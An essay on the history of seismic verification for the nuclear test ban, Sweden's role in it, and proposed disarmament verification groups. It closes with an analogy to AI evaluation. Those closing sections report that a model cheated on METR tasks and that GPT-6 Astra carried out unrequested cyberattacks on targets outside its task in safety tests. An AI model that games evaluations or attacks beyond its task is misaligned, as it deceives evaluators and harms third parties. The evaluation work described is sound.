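Verification became the task of the commission's Working Group B, which Ola Dahlman chaired from the commission's first year until 2006. (Ringdal and colleagues date the working group's formal creation to 1997.) Dahlman had chaired the scientists who designed the system for 13 years before leading the government delegates who had to agree on how to build it. Other scientists from the Group also moved to Working Group B, including Frode Ringdal, who was a task leader there until 2016, and Svein Mykkeltveit, who held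 similar posts until 2019.

Some of their work in Vienna dealt with problems the Group had left unsolved. The Group's 1978 design had called for regional tables of travel times, and in 1999 Ringdal started an international project to correct location errors across the IMS. Specialists from about twenty countries met annually for five years, and their results were essential to calibrating the seismic network.

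The prototype centre in Arlington supplied the new centre in Vienna with some of its trained staff and with its software, which engineers installed in stages. In February 2000 Vienna took over the regular distribution of data and bulletins to the signatories. By then analysts had used the software on live data for five years. That same year the secretariat certified its first monitoring station, NORSAR's 30-year-old large array in Norway.

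### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons in this century. The monitoring system detected all six of its tests. The Vienna centre measured these body-wave magnitudes:

| Test | Magnitude (mb) |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 |

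Magnitude values vary slightly with the choice of stations and averaging method, which is why Anderson and Selby's worked example used 4.62 for the 2009 test. The difference between the first test, in 2006, and the last, in 2017, is much larger. It is two units of magnitude, which means the P-waves were about 100 times as strong in 2017.

The network was about 60 per cent complete in 2006. Tibor Tóth, then head of the CTBTO, writes in a comment in Johnson's book that 20 seismic and radionuclide stations detected that year's test. Sixty-one seismic stations recorded the 2009 test, 94 recorded the 2013 test, and more than 100 recorded the 2017 test. The increase came partly from new stations and partly from larger explosions.

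Proving that the explosions were nuclear was harder. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected radioactive xenon that matched a release from North Korea. After the 2013 test, it took 55 days for a Japanese station to detect xenon. Analysts could not firmly link any gas detected by the network to the other four tests. The seismic evidence for an explosion was still clear, despite the unusually strong surface waves of the early tests.

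North Korea's tests showed that the system could detect and locate an explosion within hours and report it to all the signatories. They were fairly easy cases, however, because North Korea announced them and used the same site each time, and every explosion was large enough for stations on other continents to record. The network missed two Indian explosions of less than a kiloton in 1998, although Ringdal and colleagues write that it detected all the Indian and Pakistani tests that year.

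### The monitoring system today

By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples, or about 91 per cent of the system. The certified stations included 45 of the 50 primary and 110 of the 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Another eight stations were complete but awaiting certification. The gas sensors were further behind, with 26 of the planned 40 certified.

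Keeping the stations running is now as much of a problem as finishing the network. More than 130 of them needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. The CTBTO has postponed replacing some equipment that is past its intended life, and the signatories are still discussing how to treat the auxiliary stations. They have also decided not to increase the organisation's budget for 2026 and 2027, even to match inflation.

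Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said in Chernenko's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, a November 2026 interview in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the network can now detect a 500-ton nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. That is half the size it was designed to detect and about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. He added that the network would never be able to detect explosions with yields close to zero. Explosions in a cavity are harder to detect because the cavity weakens the seismic signal. If it weakened the signal as much as in the Sterling test, a one-kiloton explosion would look like an ordinary one of about 14 tons, far below the 500 tons the network can detect worldwide.

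### A treaty still not in force

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to a fact sheet from the CTBTO (2026). The latest was Tonga, which did both on 7 July. The nine states still blocking entry into force fall into two groups:

- **Signed but not ratified:** China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States.
- **Not signed:** India, North Korea and Pakistan.

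The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. This surprised Johnson, who had seen the American delegation insist on a strong monitoring system and get everything it considered essential. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. *Tried and tested* (Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Russian officials wanted to restore "strategic parity" with the United States, which had never ratified. Russia remained a signatory, however. All 32 of its monitoring facilities have been certified since December 2023, and Floyd says they still send data to Vienna.

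On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start nuclear testing on an equal basis" with Russia and China. Lederer's (2026) *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reports that he accused both countries of testing secretly, which they deny. The United States then voted for the first time against the UN's resolution supporting the treaty, and was the only country to vote against it. Russian officials have said that Russia would resume testing if the United States did. *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, reports that in October 2026 Washington had still not made clear whether it intended to carry out nuclear explosions.

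The monitoring system cannot settle these accusations if the alleged tests were very small or muffled. As part of an effort to improve its own ability to detect such tests, the US government imitated a muffled nuclear explosion by setting off a large conventional explosive in a cavity about 300 metres below the Nevada test site, and recorded the seismic waves. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment with the American allegations against China.

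Under the treaty, a government that suspected a nuclear test could ask for an explanation and then request an inspection. Inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, so for now the CTBTO can only rehearse them. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in an exercise in the Namibian desert. Some acted as inspectors, some as officials of the inspected country, and some as the governments that had requested the inspection. It was the third such exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014 (Africanews, *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026).

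## What neutrality contributed and what it did not

Sweden proposed the Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismic design became the core of the treaty's monitoring system, and two Swedes chaired it for twenty years. Sweden could have helped the two blocs agree by making proposals, chairing the work, supplying data that neither superpower controlled, and winning trust that an ally of either side could not have won. Only winning that trust depended directly on neutrality. A NATO member with good seismologists could have done much of the rest, as Norway, Britain and Canada did.

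### What the successful proposal asked for

Neutral and non-aligned states made several proposals for verifying a test ban, and the superpowers treated them very differently.

| Proposal | What the superpowers would have had to accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of the eight, April 1962 | A small scientific commission that reports on suspicious events | No commission followed |
| The eight's suggestion on inspections, summer 1962 | A commission with a large non-aligned membership that decides which events to inspect | The Western powers refused |
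| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 | Scientific work without any judgement on compliance | The conference agreed within three months |
| Six-nation offer, 1985–86 | A halt in testing, with foreign observers | The United States refused |

The suggestion on inspections responded to a Western draft treaty of August 1962, which provided for an International Scientific Commission with four Western, four Eastern and seven non-aligned members. According to Richards and Zavales, the eight tried to placate the Soviet Union by proposing that the whole commission, rather than the opposing nuclear power, choose the events to inspect. If the commission had voted by simple majority, each bloc would have needed four of the seven non-aligned votes to win. The Western governments were willing to let non-aligned scientists set standards for instruments, but not decide whether an inspection took place.

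All four proposals came mainly from countries outside the alliances, so neutrality cannot explain why only one of them succeeded. The Group required the superpowers to give up much less than the other three proposals would have. Four cases over 24 years are weak evidence, since much else changed in that time, but they suggest that the limits in Sweden's draft mattered more than its neutrality.

Sweden's neutrality may still have made the proposal more acceptable to the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States were arguing in 1976 that seismology could not verify a complete ban, and Moscow would have had reason to suspect a technical group that either of them proposed. A proposal from Canada, Japan or the Netherlands might have been more acceptable than one from Britain or the United States. All three supported the Swedish proposal at once, but unlike Sweden, none of them had been promoting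 the idea for a decade.

### How the Group's leaders explain its success

Dahlman, who chaired the Group from 1983, does not mention neutrality among the lessons he draws from its work. He gives much of the credit to the Group's formal link with the Geneva disarmament conference, which made it easier for governments to send experts and invest in stations and tests. He also credits the long mandate and the Group's freedom to choose its own leaders, which kept the work consistent. The experts met for only four weeks a year, but hundreds of people in many countries built stations and analysed data between meetings. Other leaders of the Group put this commitment by national institutions first.

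These are participants' accounts. A Swedish chairman might hesitate to praise his own country's neutrality, and people who have spent twenty years on a project tend to think well of how they organised it. Ringdal and colleagues were also writing about their own institute when they described Norway's part. A Soviet expert's private opinion of the two Swedish chairmen would be better evidence of whether their nationality mattered.

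Other appointments provide some indirect evidence. The Soviet bloc accepted a Norwegian as the Group's scientific secretary throughout its existence, and a Canadian coordinated the second global trial. During the treaty negotiations, a German and then a Swede led the working group on verification, and a Dutchman produced the final text. When Dahlman stepped down as chairman of the verification working group in Vienna, Hein Haak of the Netherlands succeeded him. By the 1990s, delegations would accept a chairman from a NATO country.

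In 1976 the two sides might not have accepted a chairman from a country that was not neutral. A chairman decides who drafts a disputed passage and when to stop arguing about it, and in a body that works by consensus, a suspicious member can block everything. A Swede was a safe choice for both sides. But the Group could keep the same chairman for as long as it liked, and with that much time, a capable person from any of several other countries could probably have earned its confidence.

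### Norway's array and American money

The case that neutrality mattered is weakest for seismic data. In 1968 Norway, a NATO member, and the United States agreed to build the large NORSAR array with American money. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the Americans were particularly interested in Soviet tests, but they also used the array to judge how well they had hidden their own. If the array missed an American test, Soviet stations had presumably missed it too. PRIO adds that when researchers compared the array's recordings with both countries' test records after the Cold War, they found that it had recorded every test. That is hard to take literally for the smallest explosions, but it shows how highly people rated the array.

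According to the CTBTO, the array can detect events below magnitude 4 up to 10,000 kilometres away, and this performance led to the choice of arrays for many other sites in the treaty's monitoring system. The negotiators therefore copied a design that came from a NATO member and had begun as an American investment.

American money had earlier changed the whole field. In 1959 a panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismological research, roughly 26 times the $0.7 million or so that pure seismology in the United States had been receiving. The government provided that much. The programme included a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States. Hagfors was a good observatory, but no neutral country could have paid for anything on this scale.

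By 1995 the same computers were processing data from neutral and allied stations. A report by NORSAR (1995) lists the stations connected to its processing centre, which included the Hagfors array in Sweden, the FINESS array in Finland, a German array and one at Apatity in Russia. The official it names as responsible worked for the US Air Force Technical Applications Center, which monitors foreign nuclear tests. Its predecessor had detected the first Soviet test in 1949. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the air force obtained the resources for a worldwide network of acoustic, radiological and seismic stations because of that success.

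Sweden's publications were a more distinctive contribution, because any delegation could use FOA's lists. But published findings could go unnoticed. One Swedish station and six in the new American network recorded the first Soviet underground test, on 11 October 1961, and an FOA report discussed it in December 1962. Yet newspapers and officials treated a Soviet test in February 1962 as the first, and the earlier one was not widely listed until the 1980s.

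Neutrality also indirectly affected the data, because it was one reason for the large defence research budgets that had built up FOA. It may therefore have contributed more to Sweden's expertise than to its reputation.

### Americans at Semipalatinsk

In the late 1980s the superpowers gave each other access to their test sites, which neither had ever given a neutral state.

A private American environmental organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, took the first step in May 1986, when it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side's scientists would set up seismic stations near the other's main test site. By July, American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, and after it resumed in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off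 their instruments during its tests.

The stations therefore could not monitor Soviet testing, but they measured how quiet the ground was and how well high-frequency waves travelled through Kazakhstan. Both determine how small an explosion regional stations can identify. The stations' presence also showed that the Soviet government would allow foreign instruments on its territory, after decades of treating them as a cover for espionage.

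The second step was an official one, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side placed sensors close to the explosion and compared the results with seismic estimates. The experiment prepared the way for new verification rules for the 150-kiloton limit of 1974, which entered into force in December 1990.

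In August 1986, only weeks after the Americans had begun recording in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms through the Group. Neither step needed a neutral intermediary. Gorbachev's policy of greater openness probably explains both, and it achieved more in one summer than Swedish diplomacy had in ten years.

But the direct route had a narrower purpose. The 1988 experiment measured large explosions that both governments had announced. Verifying a worldwide ban also meant detecting small, secret tests in any country, which required stations on every continent and procedures that dozens of governments would accept. The Group was working on both. Someone still had to organise this work, but the task did not require that person to be neutral.

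### Sweden's secret partners

If trust in Swedish impartiality was important, it rested on incomplete knowledge of Sweden's intelligence ties to the United States and Britain. An internal paper leaked by Edward Snowden (NSA, 2013) describes FRA, the Swedish signals intelligence agency, as a "trusted" partner and dates its relationship with its American counterpart to 1954. The two worked together under the UKUSA agreement, through which the United States, Britain and three other English-speaking countries share intercepted signals. Britain took the lead in exchanging intercepted communications with the Swedes, and the United States in exchanging data on radar and other electronic emissions. Separate agreements replaced this arrangement in 2004.

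The Swedish public learned of the paper in December 2013, from reports such as The Local's *Cold War treaty confirms Sweden was not neutral* (2013). SVT, the public broadcaster, noted in *Read the Snowden documents from the NSA* that governments of different parties had kept up the image of neutrality for decades. Sweden was still neutral in the sense used here, because it belonged to neither alliance and had not promised to fight for one, so The Local's headline goes a little too far. But Sweden was not impartial, because it was secretly helping one side to watch the other.

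The cooperation did not depend on friendly relations in public. Sweden and the United States quarrelled bitterly over the Vietnam War between 1965 and 1975, when Sweden proposed its detection club and opened Hagfors, but their military and intelligence ties remained strong.

FOA played a part in this. According to Agrell's *Sweden and the dilemmas of neutral intelligence liaison* (2007), Sweden's links with the West were most extensive in military technology and intelligence. Agrell notes that FOA was involved in Swedish surveillance flights over the Baltic in the early 1950s and helped develop sensors for the aircraft. Both of the Group's chairmen later came from FOA. There is no sign that FOA's seismologists took part in the flights or that the data exchange was a cover for intelligence work. However, the Swedish authorities were still withholding the key documents on these relationships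 in 2005, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

In late 1954 the US Air Force surveyed possible places for a station to detect nuclear tests and found both Norway and Sweden suitable. Its *Memorandum, Re Detection Site in Sweden* (1955), a single page classified top secret, followed a year later, on 21 October. The archive's catalogue lists among its subjects the American detection network, the Swedish defence staff, a General Ljungdahl, and negotiations. The air force evidently wanted a site in Sweden and was pursuing it through the Swedish military, but the catalogue entry does not show that Sweden agreed or that anyone built a station. The Hagfors observatory opened 14 years later under Swedish control, and the memorandum does not prove that it was an American project.

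### What Moscow knew

The Soviet government knew that Sweden was spying on it. In June 1952 Soviet fighters shot down a Swedish surveillance aircraft over the Baltic, and three days later shot down another Swedish military plane searching for it. Moscow also had a well-placed source in Colonel Wennerström, the disarmament specialist whom Swedish police arrested in 1963. He could have told his handlers a good deal about Sweden's Western contacts, though this does not establish that they knew about the 1954 arrangement in detail.

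Moscow nevertheless cooperated with the Swedes, and in 1983 its experts joined the unanimous vote for a second chairman from FOA. Soviet leaders may have underestimated how close Sweden was to the West. They may also have had no need for an impartial chairman, because the chairman could do them little harm. He had no authority to declare that a Soviet earthquake was a bomb, and the Soviet experts could refuse to endorse any report they disliked.

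The second explanation fits the evidence better. All three of Moscow's conditions for the detection club in 1966 limited what other countries could demand or decide, and none concerned Swedish loyalties. Sweden was also useful to the Soviet Union in public, because Swedish delegates argued that a ban was verifiable while American and British delegates disagreed.

Open data further reduced the need for trust, especially once stations sent waveforms that foreign seismologists could remeasure. If a Swedish analyst had falsified an arrival time, the false time would probably not have been consistent with those from other countries. More checks are available now. Dahlman points out that research institutions have built many stations as good as those in the treaty's network, and that together they can monitor a given area far better than the official stations alone.

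This protection is weakest for very small explosions, which perhaps only one or two stations record, and for governments that have no seismologists to do the checking. Such governments still benefit from an analyst with no stake in the result. Despite its secret ties, Sweden filled that role more convincingly than either superpower, because it published its lists and counted American tests as well as Soviet ones.

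### Good enough by the late 1960s

The discussion so far has assumed that better verification would have brought a test ban closer. Richards and Zavales judge that seismologists had met the American standard of 1963 by the late 1960s. If they are right, this assumption is doubtful for the Group's whole lifetime.

Their standard is magnitude 4.75, the threshold that the United States proposed for a limited underground ban in 1960. Two developments made it attainable. In 1962, better records led American researchers to lower their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above that magnitude from about 100 a year to about 40. Seismologists also discovered the difference between the surface waves of earthquakes and explosions that underlies the mb–Ms test. In one comparison from 1963, most earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from any explosion with similar short-period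 waves. The discovery came too late to affect that year's treaty.

Richards and Zavales then cite a later study of events with an mb of 4.5 or more. Seismologists could identify 90 per cent of these as earthquakes because they were more than 30 kilometres deep or more than 25 kilometres out at sea. The mb–Ms test could identify all the rest. If there are 7,500 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, there should be about 2,400 above 4.5. Depth and location would identify all but about 240 of them, leaving fewer than one a day for the mb–Ms test.

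Richards and Zavales concede that the American-built network would have needed more stations to cover Europe and Asia adequately, so part of its capability was only potential. A threshold of magnitude 4.75 would also have left small explosions outside the ban, as well as larger ones muffled in a cavity. Someone who wanted to ban every test and be highly confident of catching violations could still call the seismology of 1970 inadequate.

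The question of how much confidence is enough is political, as Richards and Zavales emphasise. They criticise a 1958 American panel, led by the physicist Hans Bethe, because it judged the political merits of a ban as well as the technical means of monitoring it, but included no diplomat or political scientist. They establish that seismologists met the standard the United States had set in 1963, but they cannot show that the United States was obliged to keep to it.

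What governments said about testing itself is better evidence that political will was the obstacle, because no seismic network could have changed the positions they took. In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the limited treaty conditional on an extensive programme of underground tests, and Kennedy agreed. In 1986 the Reagan administration said it would need to test for as long as the country relied on nuclear deterrence.

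Verification was more than a pretext, however. Richards and Zavales believe that doubts about seismology did much to prevent a comprehensive treaty between 1958 and 1963, when Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all apparently favoured one. Mistaken estimates by American experts did real damage in those years. Independent seismologists with good data might have corrected them, but Sweden did not yet have Hagfors, and the neutral states had no scientific forum. Most of their technical help came later, after the years when it could have made the most difference.

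### Did the experts' work delay a treaty?

Mexico's charge in 1976 that the expert meetings were a smokescreen had some basis in earlier technical talks, which had given governments more to argue about. In 1958 Eisenhower had called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that scientists would settle the details of a treaty that was already certain, but the Americans meant that scientists would find out whether a treaty was possible. When new data from Nevada cast doubt on the scientists' results, the governments convened another technical group in late 1959. Its members could not agree on a joint statement, and the Soviet, British and American delegations each attached their own views to the report.

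The Group could have served the same purpose. It always had work under way, so any government that did not want to negotiate could say that the seismologists were still busy. The Group delivered its first design in 1978, but the Geneva conference did not begin negotiating a treaty until 16 years later.

Dahlman replies that nobody regarded the Group's work as a substitute for negotiations or as a commitment to start them. He ran the Group, so he can speak for its experts better than for every foreign ministry, but the chronology supports him. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held their own test-ban talks from 1977 to 1980, while the Group was meeting, so its existence did not stop them from negotiating. When the United States later refused to discuss a ban, it cited its need for tests as a reason, and that need would have remained if the Group had been abolished.

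His larger claim is that preparing a verification system before negotiations proved possible and very useful. The events of the 1990s support this, though they do not show that the preparation was essential. Once the main nuclear powers had changed their policies, the negotiators finished the treaty in 31 months. They had a seismic design that experts had been testing for a decade, but they also agreed on networks for radioactivity, infrasound and underwater sound, for which nobody had carried out comparable global trials. Diplomats could evidently agree on a monitoring network without twenty years of preparation, although for these three they had the seismic network as a model.

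The preparation probably mattered more after the signing, when the new organisation in Vienna could build on the prototype centre. Without that preparation, governments might still have signed in 1996, but they would have waited longer for a working system.

### After Finland and Sweden joined NATO

Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, so two of Europe's most active neutral states in test-ban seismology are no longer neutral. This matters very little for the data, since any signatory can check recordings from the Finnish and Swedish arrays against those from other countries. Norway's stations are part of the treaty's monitoring system even though they have always belonged to a NATO member.

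Sweden has more to lose as a sponsor of new ideas. It is now a formal ally of three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France. Moscow would see a Swedish proposal about American or Russian testing as an alliance position, or Washington would see it as a break with the alliance. Swedish officials might also consult their allies before making one. Sweden's Cold War governments had secret ties to protect, but they could still campaign openly against American tests, as Palme did.

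Austria and Switzerland remain outside NATO, and many non-aligned states have their own seismologists and stations. Any of these states could propose or chair a new scientific group. But no other neutral or non-aligned state in the Group's history combined a national observatory, a defence research institute and technical advisers in Geneva as Sweden did, and a successor would need years to build that combination.

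## Copying the Group for warhead dismantlement and for AI measurement

In 2013 Ola Dahlman proposed a successor to the Group to help with dismantling nuclear warheads. If a state promises to dismantle warheads, other governments will want evidence that the objects it dismantled were real warheads and that nobody has built new ones from the material. Dahlman quoted Britain's Royal Society, which had pointed out in 2010 that no international group focused on the scientific problems of nuclear disarmament.

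Dahlman suggested an International Scientific Network, open to scientists and institutions in every country. Its nodes, at institutions around the world, would each cover one field or application. One or two experts would coordinate each node, and a small secretariat would connect the nodes. He had already seen outside scientists respond well to a similar request. In 2008 the test-ban organisation in Vienna launched a project to assess its monitoring system, and by June 2009 scientists had completed more than 200 studies. More than 600 people from 100 countries attended the conference on the results.

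The proposed network lacked the formal link to a negotiating body that Dahlman valued highly in the Group. He acknowledged that there was no forum to attach it to. He had also concluded from the Vienna project that occasional meetings and publications could not make substantial progress on a problem as complex as disarmament. A volunteer network can produce studies, but a global trial needs governments to pay for equipment and staff.

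### From workshops to a United Nations group

VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, looked for a government mandate instead. With research support from Norway's foreign ministry, it planned four regional consultations on a new group of scientific experts. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) describes the first two, in Vienna and Pretoria that April. Thirty-three researchers, diplomats and policymakers from eleven countries took part in a personal capacity.

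The participants wanted the UN General Assembly to create the group, so that every state would have a share in it whether or not it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also wanted a mandate that governments could interpret to suit their own policies. A party to the treaty could say it was meeting its disarmament obligations under Article VI, and a state outside the treaty could cite its UN membership. The 1976 mandate had offered similar freedom, because a government could send seismologists to Geneva without endorsing a test ban.

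Unlike the seismologists, who had known what they were looking for, the participants in Vienna and Pretoria still had to define "nuclear disarmament verification", which could mean checking the dismantlement of warheads, the disposal of their material, or a state's accounts of how much material it holds.

By then the United Nations had begun its own study. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 175 to 0 to set up a group of governmental experts, which would meet three times in 2018 and 2019. *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), the report of a preparatory conference, suggested that the group's greatest success might be that it was meeting at all.

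The UN General Assembly's 2019 resolution *Nuclear disarmament verification* provided for a second group of governmental experts, which would meet in Geneva for four one-week sessions in 2021 and 2022. Its task included considering the concept of a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts. The *Final report of the Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* discusses the concept, but the members did not agree to recommend it. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the Russian Federation said the members had also not agreed on whether to develop verification methods before there were disarmament negotiations in which to use them.

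Dahlman's main lesson from the Group was that scientists can usefully prepare a verification system in advance. Russia was questioning this, but Moscow had been more willing to try such preparation in 1977, when Soviet experts joined the Group.

Supporters of a new group went ahead without a consensus. The UN General Assembly resolution *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) passed by 164 votes to 1, with one abstention. The resolution requested a report on how to establish the group. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) reminded governments of this request in a letter. In its reply, the European Union welcomed the earlier expert work but said that verification was "not an end in itself".

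Brazil and Norway then drafted a resolution to create the group. Brazil had joined the Geneva conference in 1962 as one of the eight members outside the alliances, while Norway belongs to NATO. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the Brazilian delegate said the experts would not meet until 2027, so that they would cost the UN nothing in 2026.

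The United States voted against the resolution anyway, citing the cost. Its delegate said the United States shared the aim of better verification, but that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences", and blamed China and Russia. Egypt voted in favour but warned that the nuclear powers might use the work as a pretext for delay. Mexico had made a similar complaint about a smokescreen in 1976. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records the American and Egyptian statements.

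By October 2026 the UN had named 21 experts, according to PressAfrik's *Désarmement nucléaire*, a news report from Senegal. The political timing was bad, because the latest conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed and New START, which had limited American and Russian arsenals, had expired. Other preparatory work continues. UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026) announces six policy memos by an expert panel, to be presented in Geneva on 10 December.

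The new group resembles the old one mainly in name. Any member of the Geneva conference could send experts to the Group, which reported directly to the conference and could run trials with real stations. The new group has 21 members, and its resolution only invites the conference to reflect on its report. The Brazilian delegate described it as a platform for scientific exchange that would organise existing information and expand on it. If its members only write a report, they will repeat what the seismologists had done by 1978, but not the later trials that exposed the faults in the seismologists' design.

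### Why a warhead is harder to measure than an earthquake

A good seismic station can record the P-wave from a nuclear test 10,000 kilometres away, without the testing state's permission. An intact warhead gives off weak radiation that instruments can detect only at close range. Inspectors therefore have to go to the warhead, and they need the owner's permission to do so.

*Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* contrasts seismic monitoring with on-site inspection. Seismologists could continue designing a network while diplomats were deadlocked, but inspections were so intrusive that nobody could separate the technical questions from the political ones. The Group avoided inspections because its mandate covered only seismology, whereas experts on dismantlement would have to start with them.

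The inspectors would have to follow each warhead from its storage site to the dismantling plant, and then its material to a secure store. They could put tags and seals on the containers to show whether anyone had switched or opened one. If they lost sight of a container for an hour, the owner might replace the warhead with a dummy. They would also need to measure the object at least once to confirm that it was a warhead, since a seal can't show what is inside a container.

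Radiation measurements can reveal what material a warhead contains and roughly how much, and both can be design secrets. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other states make such weapons. Dahlman calls the solution "proliferation resistant transparency", which means that inspectors learn that the owner has dismantled a warhead, but not how to build one. Britain and Norway spent several years studying how to do this. One of their tools was the information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement but shows the inspectors only a simple result, such as a green light if the object meets agreed criteria.

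This solves the secrecy problem by removing the safeguard that worked best in seismology, where a government that doubted the data centre's bulletin could get the waveforms and measure them again. The inspector sees only a green light and cannot check the measurement behind it, so he has to trust the device. The owner has to trust it too, and may fear that it contains a hidden transmitter.

Random selection could reduce this mutual suspicion. Suppose the owner builds ten identical devices. The inspectors choose one at random to measure the warhead and take the other nine home to examine. If the owner has rigged one device, there is a 90 per cent chance that the inspectors will take it home rather than use it. If he has rigged all ten, every device they take home will be rigged. But this works only if the inspectors can recognise tampering, which might be hidden inside a chip. They also cannot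 examine the device they used, because its memory might contain secrets.

Other countries also could not check a warhead measurement with their own instruments. A false arrival time from one seismic station would conflict with the times from other stations, but there may be only one measurement of a warhead, taken by one device in a building that the warhead's owner controls. If a state never declares a warhead, the inspectors will have nothing to measure.

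A new group could start with a small part of this problem. *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* describes how talks on verifying the biological weapons ban failed partly because their mandate was too broad. VERTIC expected disarmament experts to need a much wider programme than the seismologists, so the disarmament experts face a similar danger. They might first run a joint trial of information barriers on radioactive objects that are not secret, much as the Group used earthquakes in its trials.

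### AI and the missing unit

Access is a similar problem for AI systems, because developers control the computers that run the most advanced ones. Companies and government institutes run evaluations, which test what a system can do, including whether it could help someone attack computer networks. An international group could try to make those evaluations comparable. The following analogy draws on the Group's history and does not describe an existing plan.

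Governments have so far used the UN mainly to discuss military AI. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) describes two votes in the committee that also dealt with disarmament verification. A Mexican resolution on the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it. A Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI passed by 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions, and provided for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in 2026.

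The United States also opposed the second resolution, although it had supported a similar one the year before. It called any attempt to settle AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and argued that this would hold back innovation. A purely technical group might attract less opposition than a regulator, as the Group did. But the United States objected to the forum as well as the rules, so a UN mandate looks unlikely for now.

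The seismologists began with an agreed quantity, mb. It had a formula, so two analysts with the same record could compare their calculations, though agencies still disagreed about the magnitude of some events. One of the nearest equivalents in AI is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

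METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. To see why the scoring matters so much, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of the same length. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Successes | Attempts counted | Success rate |
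|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Leave it out | 40 | 70 | 57% |
| Count it as success | 70 | 100 | 70% |

The model's time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule, because it succeeds less than half the time, and longer under the other two. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, it may not drop to 50 per cent until the tasks are much longer, so a moderate difference in the success rate can become a very large difference in the time horizon.

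METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest. By comparison, using the Nevada constant for an explosion in Kazakhstan would throw off the estimated yield by a factor of 3.4. METR did not consider the June figures robust. It had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures are far above that.

Better instruments would not fully resolve this. The yield of a bomb is a physical fact, and in 1988 American and Soviet scientists could check their seismic estimates with sensors near the explosion, but whether a cheating model has completed a task is partly a matter of definition. An expert group could still agree on a convention for such cases, much as the Group decided that stations should measure the strongest P-wave movement in each of four time intervals. Until then, it could ask everyone to describe the method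 they had used, as the Group did for complexity.

### Reports, access and joint trials

A common reporting format would be easier to agree on than a common score. The equivalent of Level I data would be a short list for each evaluation, giving the exact model version, the tools and computing time it had, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, and whether the developer's safeguards were switched on.

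In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the results. With OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. These figures do not measure how often the public version, with its filters on, would do the same.

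Full transcripts, which record everything the model did during a test, would be equivalent to waveforms. With the transcripts of METR's June tests, another institute could apply its own rule on cheating and recalculate the time horizon. The two institutes might still disagree about the rule, but they would know that this disagreement caused their different results.

Running the test or getting the transcripts depends on access. Anyone can download and test a model without the developer's help if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders can also test many commercial models over the internet, but only with the safeguards and settings the company provides. They need the company's cooperation to test an unreleased model with its filters off, as the British institute did.

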